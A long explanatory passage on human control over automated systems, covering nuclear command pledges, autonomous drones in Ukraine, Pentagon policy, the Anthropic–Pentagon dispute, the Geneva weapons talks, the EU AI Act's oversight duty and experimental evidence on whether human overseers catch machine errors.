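The 2022 pledge is the broadest because the word "informing" extends it to warnings and advice. But it covers only actions that a government considers critical, and an officer glancing at a screen might count as "involvement". The 2024 pledge by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower. The Soviet arrangements of 1983 would have complied with it because people would have made the final decision, even though a computer classified sunlight as a missile launch and sent the alarm up the chain by itself.

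None of the three prohibits using AI to analyse satellite data, estimate an enemy's intentions or rank a president's options. American commanders want some of this help. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve the information available to leaders but must never make the decision for them. That division of labour is sensible, but people who make their own decisions can still act on wrong information, as Captain Rogers did.

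The pledges are also hard to enforce. The first two are political statements, and the American law sets out a policy but no penalty. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution does not bind governments, and the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. Russia had made no public pledge comparable to those of the other powers by the end of that year.

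One country can't easily check another's software to see whether a human approval is real. A government may even gain from leaving some doubt. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which found that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because people have less control over whether to carry it out.

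## Armed drones in Ukraine and the treaty talks in Geneva

Even an army that wants a person to control a weapon can lose that control during an attack. In Ukraine, this often happens because a jammer cuts the radio link between the operator and the drone.

Most strike drones in Ukraine are small and cheap. An operator wearing goggles steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by its camera feed until it hits something and explodes. Jamming is often worst close to the target, because soldiers put jammers next to whatever they want to protect. The link can also fail without jamming when the drone dives behind trees or a hill and loses line of sight to the operator's antenna. The operator therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds before impact, when steering matters most.

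### What the drone does by itself

Software can take over navigation while a person still chooses the destination. Jammers also block satellite positioning, so the drone finds its position by comparing the ground below it with stored images.

*Terminal guidance* steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software finds the same pattern of pixels in each new frame and steers towards it, whether the target is a tank or an ambulance. It continues to do this even after the link to the operator fails.

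*Target recognition* uses a neural network, trained on many images, to label objects as tanks, trucks or people. By itself it only draws boxes on a screen. If the designer connects it to the guidance system, so that the drone attacks whatever the network labels a tank, the drone becomes the kind of autonomous weapon that worries campaigners.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. An operator who locks on at that distance and then loses the link can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. But a drone without terminal guidance that loses its link will usually miss or crash, and the operator can't choose where. Terminal guidance therefore gives up less human control than it seems to. A person has still chosen the target, as with the homing missiles that armies have fired for decades.

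### How much of this Ukraine uses

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that automating the final approach raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a 15% success rate, a unit uses nearly seven drones per hit, or about $2,700 at $400 a drone. A 75% rate reduces that to 1.3 drones, or about $530 plus the cost of the guidance kits.

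Bondar's figures come from the war rather than a controlled trial. Units may have given the better drones to their better crews, and manufacturers benefit from reporting high numbers. Even so, half the reported improvement would still be useful.

These kits were still rare in 2024, when Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among nearly two million. In 2025 the manufacturer Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine's government planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, so Auterion's kits would have equipped fewer than 1% of them, though other companies sell similar kits.

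| Function | Place of the human | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Chooses the destination | In use, mainly to get through jamming |
| Terminal guidance | In the loop when marking the target; out of it if the link then fails | Tens of thousands of kits by 2025, still a small share of all drones |
| Target recognition | Decides whether to attack what the software finds | In use on a large scale to search video |
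| Choosing a target on the ground and attacking it | Out of the loop | Rare; mostly claims that outsiders can't confirm |

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security site, also says that full autonomy remains rare. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. This is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon, and having the capability does not prove that the drone has used it in combat. РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, but they expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

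### Why Ukraine wants operators off the battlefield

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield." Russia hunts these operators. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and wounded soldiers now wait one to three days for evacuation. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation.

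That could mean moving the operators somewhere safer or doing without them. Fedorov wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country soon, and he wants full autonomy eventually. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days. Officials called this a first in modern warfare, but people controlled the robots from a safe distance throughout.

Each reason for removing the operator therefore supports a different remedy. Remote control protects operators from attack, but the enemy can jam a radio link. Both armies widely use drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which can't be jammed but limits their range and can snag. Neither method saves much manpower if each drone still needs its own pilot. To save manpower, one person has to direct many drones, so the drones must do more of the work themselves.

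Speed is the best reason for letting a machine fire without human approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can find and destroy an incoming attack drone without a person approving each interception. If dozens of drones approach a city together, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than an occasional wrong interception would. The targets are machines, and an interceptor that hits nothing wastes little money. A mistake could still kill people if a crewed aircraft were nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

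### Fifty seconds per target

The Cipher Brief's article warns that an army can nominally keep a human in the loop even after human approval has become meaningless. Its example is Avengers, Ukrainian software that searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People check its findings and decide which assets to attack, and the software does not fire weapons itself.

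An army that flies millions of drones can employ enough people to check every target. One reviewer working nonstop for a week would have about 50 seconds for each target. If a proper check takes five minutes, six reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which would take a staff of about 25 working 40 hours a week.

Bursts of targets are harder to staff for. At that volume, Avengers would flag about 1,700 targets on an average day. If it flagged a tenth of them within ten minutes during an assault, the six reviewers would have about 21 seconds for each. They could set aside the targets that no weapon can reach, but the rest would be urgent.

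In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as militants. The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male, and that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military disputed the account and said that analysts examined each target independently.

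Haste mostly lowers the share of the machine's errors that a person catches. Suppose 5% of 12,000 flagged targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of those 600 errors let 300 through. If haste makes them catch only 10%, they let 540 through, and all 540 are still recorded as approved by a human. These rates are invented, but an army could measure its own by slipping known errors into the review queue.

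The article recommends that armies state, for each type of mission, whether people are in, on or outside the loop, and the trade-offs this involves in speed, survivability and escalation risk. It would reserve human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and let supervised machines handle fast, high-volume defence. This is sensible, though commanders under pressure will be tempted to classify too many decisions as fast.

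### A soldier's argument for judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They wounded two other Rangers.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue against handing such decisions to machines. He accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to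 infer which from behaviour and context. Ramos thinks more data won't give a machine this ability, because in his view AI only computes and can't exercise judgment.

Ramos's story is an odd choice for this argument, since human judgement failed in the conditions where he considers it indispensable. How often a machine is wrong also matters more to the child than whether it really judges. Nobody has published a fair comparison of human and machine error rates in close combat, and an enemy who learned how the machine worked would try to make it err more often. Ramos may also be too relaxed about machines in air defence, given Patriot's record.

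The essay is more convincing about responsibility. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. If a drone had chosen the target, investigators would have had to divide the blame among the officer who launched it, the programmers, and whoever approved it for service. Human Rights Watch has long argued that this could leave nobody legally answerable for an unlawful killing. Keeping a nominal reviewer who had 21 seconds to look gives investigators someone to blame but doesn't fill that gap, and is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

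Other opponents argue that a machine that kills a person by matching a pattern violates human dignity because it reduces a life to data. A lower error rate would not satisfy them. It is harder to explain why death is any more dignified when it comes from an artillery shell, fired at a map reference by someone who never sees the victims. A supporter of the dignity argument could reply that somebody at least decided to fire the shell at those people.

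Removing operators also removes a limit on the size of an attack. If every drone needs a pilot, an army can't launch more at once than it has trained pilots. The Cipher Brief puts Ukraine's 2025 spending on attack drones at $2.8 billion, enough to buy seven million at $400 each. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a small group could launch very many of them. Apart from the danger of a flash war, sending machines instead of soldiers may also make it politically easier to start or widen a war.

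### Control, judgment and the Pentagon's directive

Campaigners usually ask for *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, popularised the phrase in 2013, arguing that "human control" alone could include a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. It later listed four elements of meaningful control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings; human judgement and the chance to intervene in time; and accountability afterwards.

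An operator who marks a tank on a clear picture and then loses the link could plausibly meet this standard, at least if the drone follows only that tank and the flight is short. A reviewer who approves a target every few seconds could not, even though the reviewer is still in the loop and the drone operator is not. The standard is vague about how much time and information are enough, so governments can endorse the phrase without agreeing on much.

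The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control." Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

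Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive adversary and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't stay within the commander's limits. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander could exercise it by deciding where, when and against what to launch.

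This flexibility suits an interceptor well, but for an attack drone hunting vehicles in a town, it lets reviewers decide almost everything, and their decisions are mostly secret.

The directive may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to a Washington Post account relayed by China's state news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). By late September the government had not published the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone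 capabilities*.

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. By 2026 Britain had agreed with Ukraine to mass-produce the Octopus interceptor. Requiring human approval of every shot would rule out using Octopus as its designers intended, but requiring "context-appropriate" involvement does not. Critics want a definition because the policy's wording also allows much else.

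### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over who sets the limits on military use of AI. The military was already using Claude on classified networks. In January Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

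Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

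The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

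By their own accounts, both sides opposed using Claude in weapons without human involvement for the time being, but they disagreed about who should have the power to decide. The department's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and that an army can't depend on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer has good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it thinks the product will fail.

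"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the department on the day of the ban, published contract language that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so that clause may exclude very little. OpenAI pointed to other safeguards, including keeping its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons.

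### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. An expert group that began work in 2017 produced guiding principles in 2019 and then spent several years on a longer text. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The text could become the basis of a treaty.

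From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group met for the last time before the conference. Kommersant's *WP*, also relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian delegates deleted requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", that users take ethics into account, and that a person check the targets an algorithm selects before an attack. According to 谭, this happened on the final day, with United Nations cameras off and observers out of the room. Each of the two countries had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

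Taken literally, the requirement to check targets would have prohibited interceptors from firing without approval, even though this is probably the most defensible use of autonomy in Ukraine. A reviewer could also have satisfied the requirement with a three-second glance. Losing the words "predictably" and "reliably" mattered more than losing this requirement, because those words apply to the weapon itself and match the first element of meaningful human control.

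In October, 163 states backed a call in a United Nations committee to negotiate a binding instrument. Seven countries then proposed that the Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, start those negotiations. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which forced delegates into informal sessions. On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

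The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Delegates told the newspaper that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

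| State or group | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Wanted a treaty negotiated within a year |
| Russia | Opposed; considers existing humanitarian law sufficient |
| United States | Opposed; proposed a five-year timetable |
| Israel | Opposed |
| Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
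| France | Sought a mixture of binding and non-binding rules |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or were ready to |

The reports differ on France. РБК-Украина lists it with Britain and Germany as an opponent of a binding law, while HeadTopics describes its mixed proposal. China's support may commit it to little, because its earlier papers proposed banning only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can extend their own abilities by learning. Hardly any general would want such a weapon. Ukraine's position seems at odds with Fedorov's goal of full drone autonomy, but a protocol could allow interceptors and terminal guidance while banning weapons that hunt people.

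The conference agreed that the expert group should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) adds that the group can recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the better case, since the same countries keep their veto for the next two years. Still, the group now has a deadline and a specific task, and a treaty remains possible.

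The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, as well as those that target human beings directly. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued before the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

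The ICRC's restrictions would limit the harm a drone can do even if its software is worse than its makers believed, much as caps could have saved Wiener's apprentice from the flood. A drone might be allowed to attack only armoured vehicles, inside a marked square kilometre, for twenty minutes. Commanders can set such limits without watching each attack. But an inspector who examined the drone afterwards might not be able to tell which limits had been in force, because a software update can change them in minutes.

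Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The organization's senior arms adviser, Bonnie Docherty, rejected the American timetable and said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions each took roughly that long. In both cases, willing governments had left the consensus forum and negotiated elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) now recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons.

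The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. Both treaties still reduced the use of the weapons for years, partly by making them disreputable. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. A drone treaty would face the same difficulty sooner, because the countries that border Russia have seen how drones helped Ukraine.

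## Europe's duty of human oversight and the experiments on overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act exempts military systems, and governments meeting in Geneva have not agreed on a rule about human control of weapons.

### Which machines the duty covers

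Under the AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk because of a listed use, such as acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also count as high-risk because it belongs to a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent safety assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them.

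| System | How the oversight duty applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that controls the doors of a lift | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that stops a factory robot when a person comes near | Through machinery law, which must gain matching rules | 2 August 2028 |
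| AI that steers a car or flies an airliner | Through vehicle and aviation law, as the EU revises it | No single date |
| AI that forecasts electricity demand | Not at all, because it isn't high-risk | |
| AI used only by armed forces | Not at all, because the Act exempts it | |

Of the cars, taxis, airliners, grids, missile batteries and drones described so far, only software in the grids comes directly under Article 14. The article probably would not cover the relays that spread the Spanish blackout, because the Act does not treat a device as AI if engineers wrote all the rules it follows.

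The duty was due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for products. Legislators postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

If a company puts even one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone when they could improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

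What counts as a "safety component" is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) were still out for comment in May. In examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission treats software that detects anomalies in grid data to support shutdown decisions as high-risk, but not software that warns the control room of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission reasons that such a warning is only one precaution among several, that the software doesn't act by itself, and that a false warning would not cause an outage.

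That reasoning doesn't account for warnings that never come. In Ohio in 2003, operators assumed the grid was healthy because no alarms sounded. One reason the Commission gives for leaving some grid software out of the high-risk category is also that a human operator will check the output, which helps exempt the software from a law meant to ensure that the operator can check it properly.

### What the overseer must be able to do

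Suppose a grid company buys AI software that watches for signs of instability, recommends which lines to switch and, in an emergency, disconnects customers by itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must build oversight measures into the software where technically feasible, specify measures for the grid company to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They must also enable the people overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

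| The overseer must be able to | In the grid control room |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | See which substations are sending no data, and know which conditions the developer never tested |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a recommendation because earlier ones were right |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell a predicted overload from a measured one |
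| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a recommended switch, or reconnect customers |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Turn off automatic disconnection and fall back on conventional protection |

None of this requires a person to approve every action. The software could disconnect customers within half a second and still comply if staff could monitor it, turn it off and reverse what it had done, so a human on the loop is enough. For the fastest actions, the Act seems to accept a person who can only disable the function beforehand or undo its effects afterwards, which suits the fastest layer of grid protection.

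The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities if this check would be disproportionate.

A stop button takes more design work than it seems to, because what counts as a safe state depends on the machine. Software that is holding down the voltage across a region can't stop unless something else takes over, and the operator has to know what that is.

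The provision on automation bias is weak, since it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. The flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were no better than individuals at noticing events the automated aid had missed. It also found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Spotting what the software has missed is a large part of a control-room operator's job.

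The grid company has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Authority matters because an operator who expects to be punished for a needless shutdown will hesitate to press the button. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, report serious incidents, and keep automatic logs for at least six months.

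But the company can still organise its staff as it chooses. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, no limit on how many alerts one person handles and no test of whether that person is paying attention. The 2026 amendment also softened a related duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers.

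### Whether people catch the machine's errors

A duty of oversight is useful only if overseers correct more errors than they introduce. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

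They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
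| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people often made a good AI system worse. In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds and judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each task. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI system's advice. On reviews, they scored 55% alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with advice, which was below the AI system's own 73%.

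The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so under the veto condition the difference must come from how often people caught the AI's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it. In the bird task, the combination of people and AI reduced errors from 27 per hundred to 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63%. In the review task, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

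This is awkward for Article 14 because engineers usually automate a task once the machine does it better than a person. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output did not help significantly either, although the article suggests "interpretation tools" as an aid to oversight. Dividing a task beforehand, so that the person and the AI each do what they do better, may work better, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

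The results varied widely, however, and they measure average performance rather than harm, so they can't show whether an operator prevents the rare errors that matter most. The AI in the bird experiment was also wrong about a quarter of the time, so people got far more practice at doubting it than operators of a very reliable system do.

Newer work has not overturned the main finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses software to find new experiments and add them to a running meta-analysis. In its October 2026 estimate, combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger figure doesn't show that oversight has got worse as AI has improved.

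### Trained doctors and fading skills

Training did not solve the problem in a small trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. They asked 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from the language model GPT-4o. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%.

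Assuming the false advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The doctors therefore resisted much of the bad advice, but far from all of it. They had better training than many overseers will get under the Act, and they could consult other sources.

Most of this evidence comes from decisions at a screen. About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the physical situation did not change while the participants decided. The takeover experiments with cars are closer to physical operation, but they mostly measured how fast drivers responded, not how well they judged a machine's advice.

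Colonoscopy lies in between. A doctor steers a camera through the bowel while AI marks possible growths on the video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

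Because the study was not randomised, a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors performed without the AI, not how well they supervised it. But the drop fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. It matters for Article 14 because an overseer who can no longer do the task well has little basis for using the legal power to disregard the machine.

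### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), now a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. He also argued that the requirement makes matters worse, because the promise that a person will check the results lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who becomes another case of the moral crumple zone. Uber similarly relied on its operator to make up for the delay it had put on braking.

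An experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's own research centre provides evidence for Green's view. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an algorithm, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory algorithm as a fair one. Time pressure makes such checks harder still. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who review Gmail account bans are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

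Green was writing about government decisions on people. His claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is a weaker objection to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and covered by a risk-management process, so a company can't lawfully sell an unreliable grid controller just by adding a stop button.

Still, Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite" the other requirements. Designers could not remove these risks in months of work, and an operator may well find them the hardest to notice during a shift. Bainbridge complained in 1983 that designers leave people the tasks they can't automate, and the Act comes close to requiring that practice.

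### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose, and that experiments counting right and wrong answers don't measure its other benefits. People affected by a decision can appeal to an overseer who has the power to reverse it, which lawyers call contestability. Naming an overseer also makes it possible to hold somebody accountable, and people who work with a system every day can learn how it fails and report the failures.

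The argument from contestability is strong for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant the loan after an appeal. It is weaker for physical systems, because an appeal can't undo a power cut or a collision with a pedestrian, though a household that lost power can still demand an explanation and compensation.

Accountability requires real control, which a hurried reviewer lacks. The other duties in Article 26 do more for accountability here, because logs and incident reports let investigators examine the company's decisions as well as the operator's.

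For machines that act quickly, learning is the best of the three arguments for keeping a human operator. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after several cars had entered construction zones, even though no assistant could have stopped the first car. But this kind of learning depends on people who review records and have the power to change the system. It doesn't require someone to watch every operation, so it is a poor reason to assign an operator to a machine they can't correct in time.

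### Proof before deployment

Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to prove that it works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence for its proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The AI Act includes parts of this. The developer must identify the oversight measures before selling the system and assess them in its technical documentation. But for software in critical infrastructure, the developer normally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Some users of high-risk AI must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe their human oversight. Specified critical infrastructure is exempt, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A grid company can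 therefore start using its software without a public review or any demonstration that its operators catch the software's mistakes.

The company could measure this fairly simply by planting 60 faults in simulator sessions over several months and counting how many its operators caught. If they caught 45, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63 to 84%. The company should also count how often they overrode correct actions, because operators who rejected every action would catch all 60 faults. Operators who know they are in a simulator will be more alert than usual, so unannounced tests during ordinary shifts would be better where they are safe. Many airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

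The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators some basis to ask for such results. A regulator could reasonably argue that a developer who has never tested whether people notice the system's errors can't know that those people can oversee it effectively. The Act's technical standards could make this explicit by requiring developers to measure how often overseers catch errors, and the postponement to December 2027 leaves time to add this requirement.

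## What the two camps claim about the future of civilisation

A grid company can test whether its operators catch the software's faults, but nobody can run a similar test of whether humanity will keep control of its machines. People who argue about that question rely on history, a few revealing cases and forecasts. Few of them write about operators directly, but the optimists assume that someone will control the machines, and the alarmists explain why there may no longer be anyone who does.

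### Every delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023) makes the boldest optimist argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that AI can prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He argues that slowing AI down delays these benefits and so causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". His venture capital firm, which profits when technology companies grow, published the manifesto on its website.

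Evidence supports the first premise for cars, since Waymo's taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers. American roads kill roughly 40,000 people a year. If driverless cars eventually did all the driving and halved the death rate, a policy that delayed the whole changeover by a year would lead to about 20,000 more deaths in total. Almost all of those deaths would come much later, because Waymo's taxis drive only four million miles a week, about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Halving the death rate over that distance saves about one life a year.

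So delay can do great harm, but it doesn't follow that "any deceleration" leads to deaths. A delay saves lives if engineers use it to fix a deadly fault. If Boeing had spent another year giving the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control a second sensor, airlines would have kept flying older and very safe 737s, and the 346 people who died in the two crashes would probably have lived. Rushing can also slow a technology down. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

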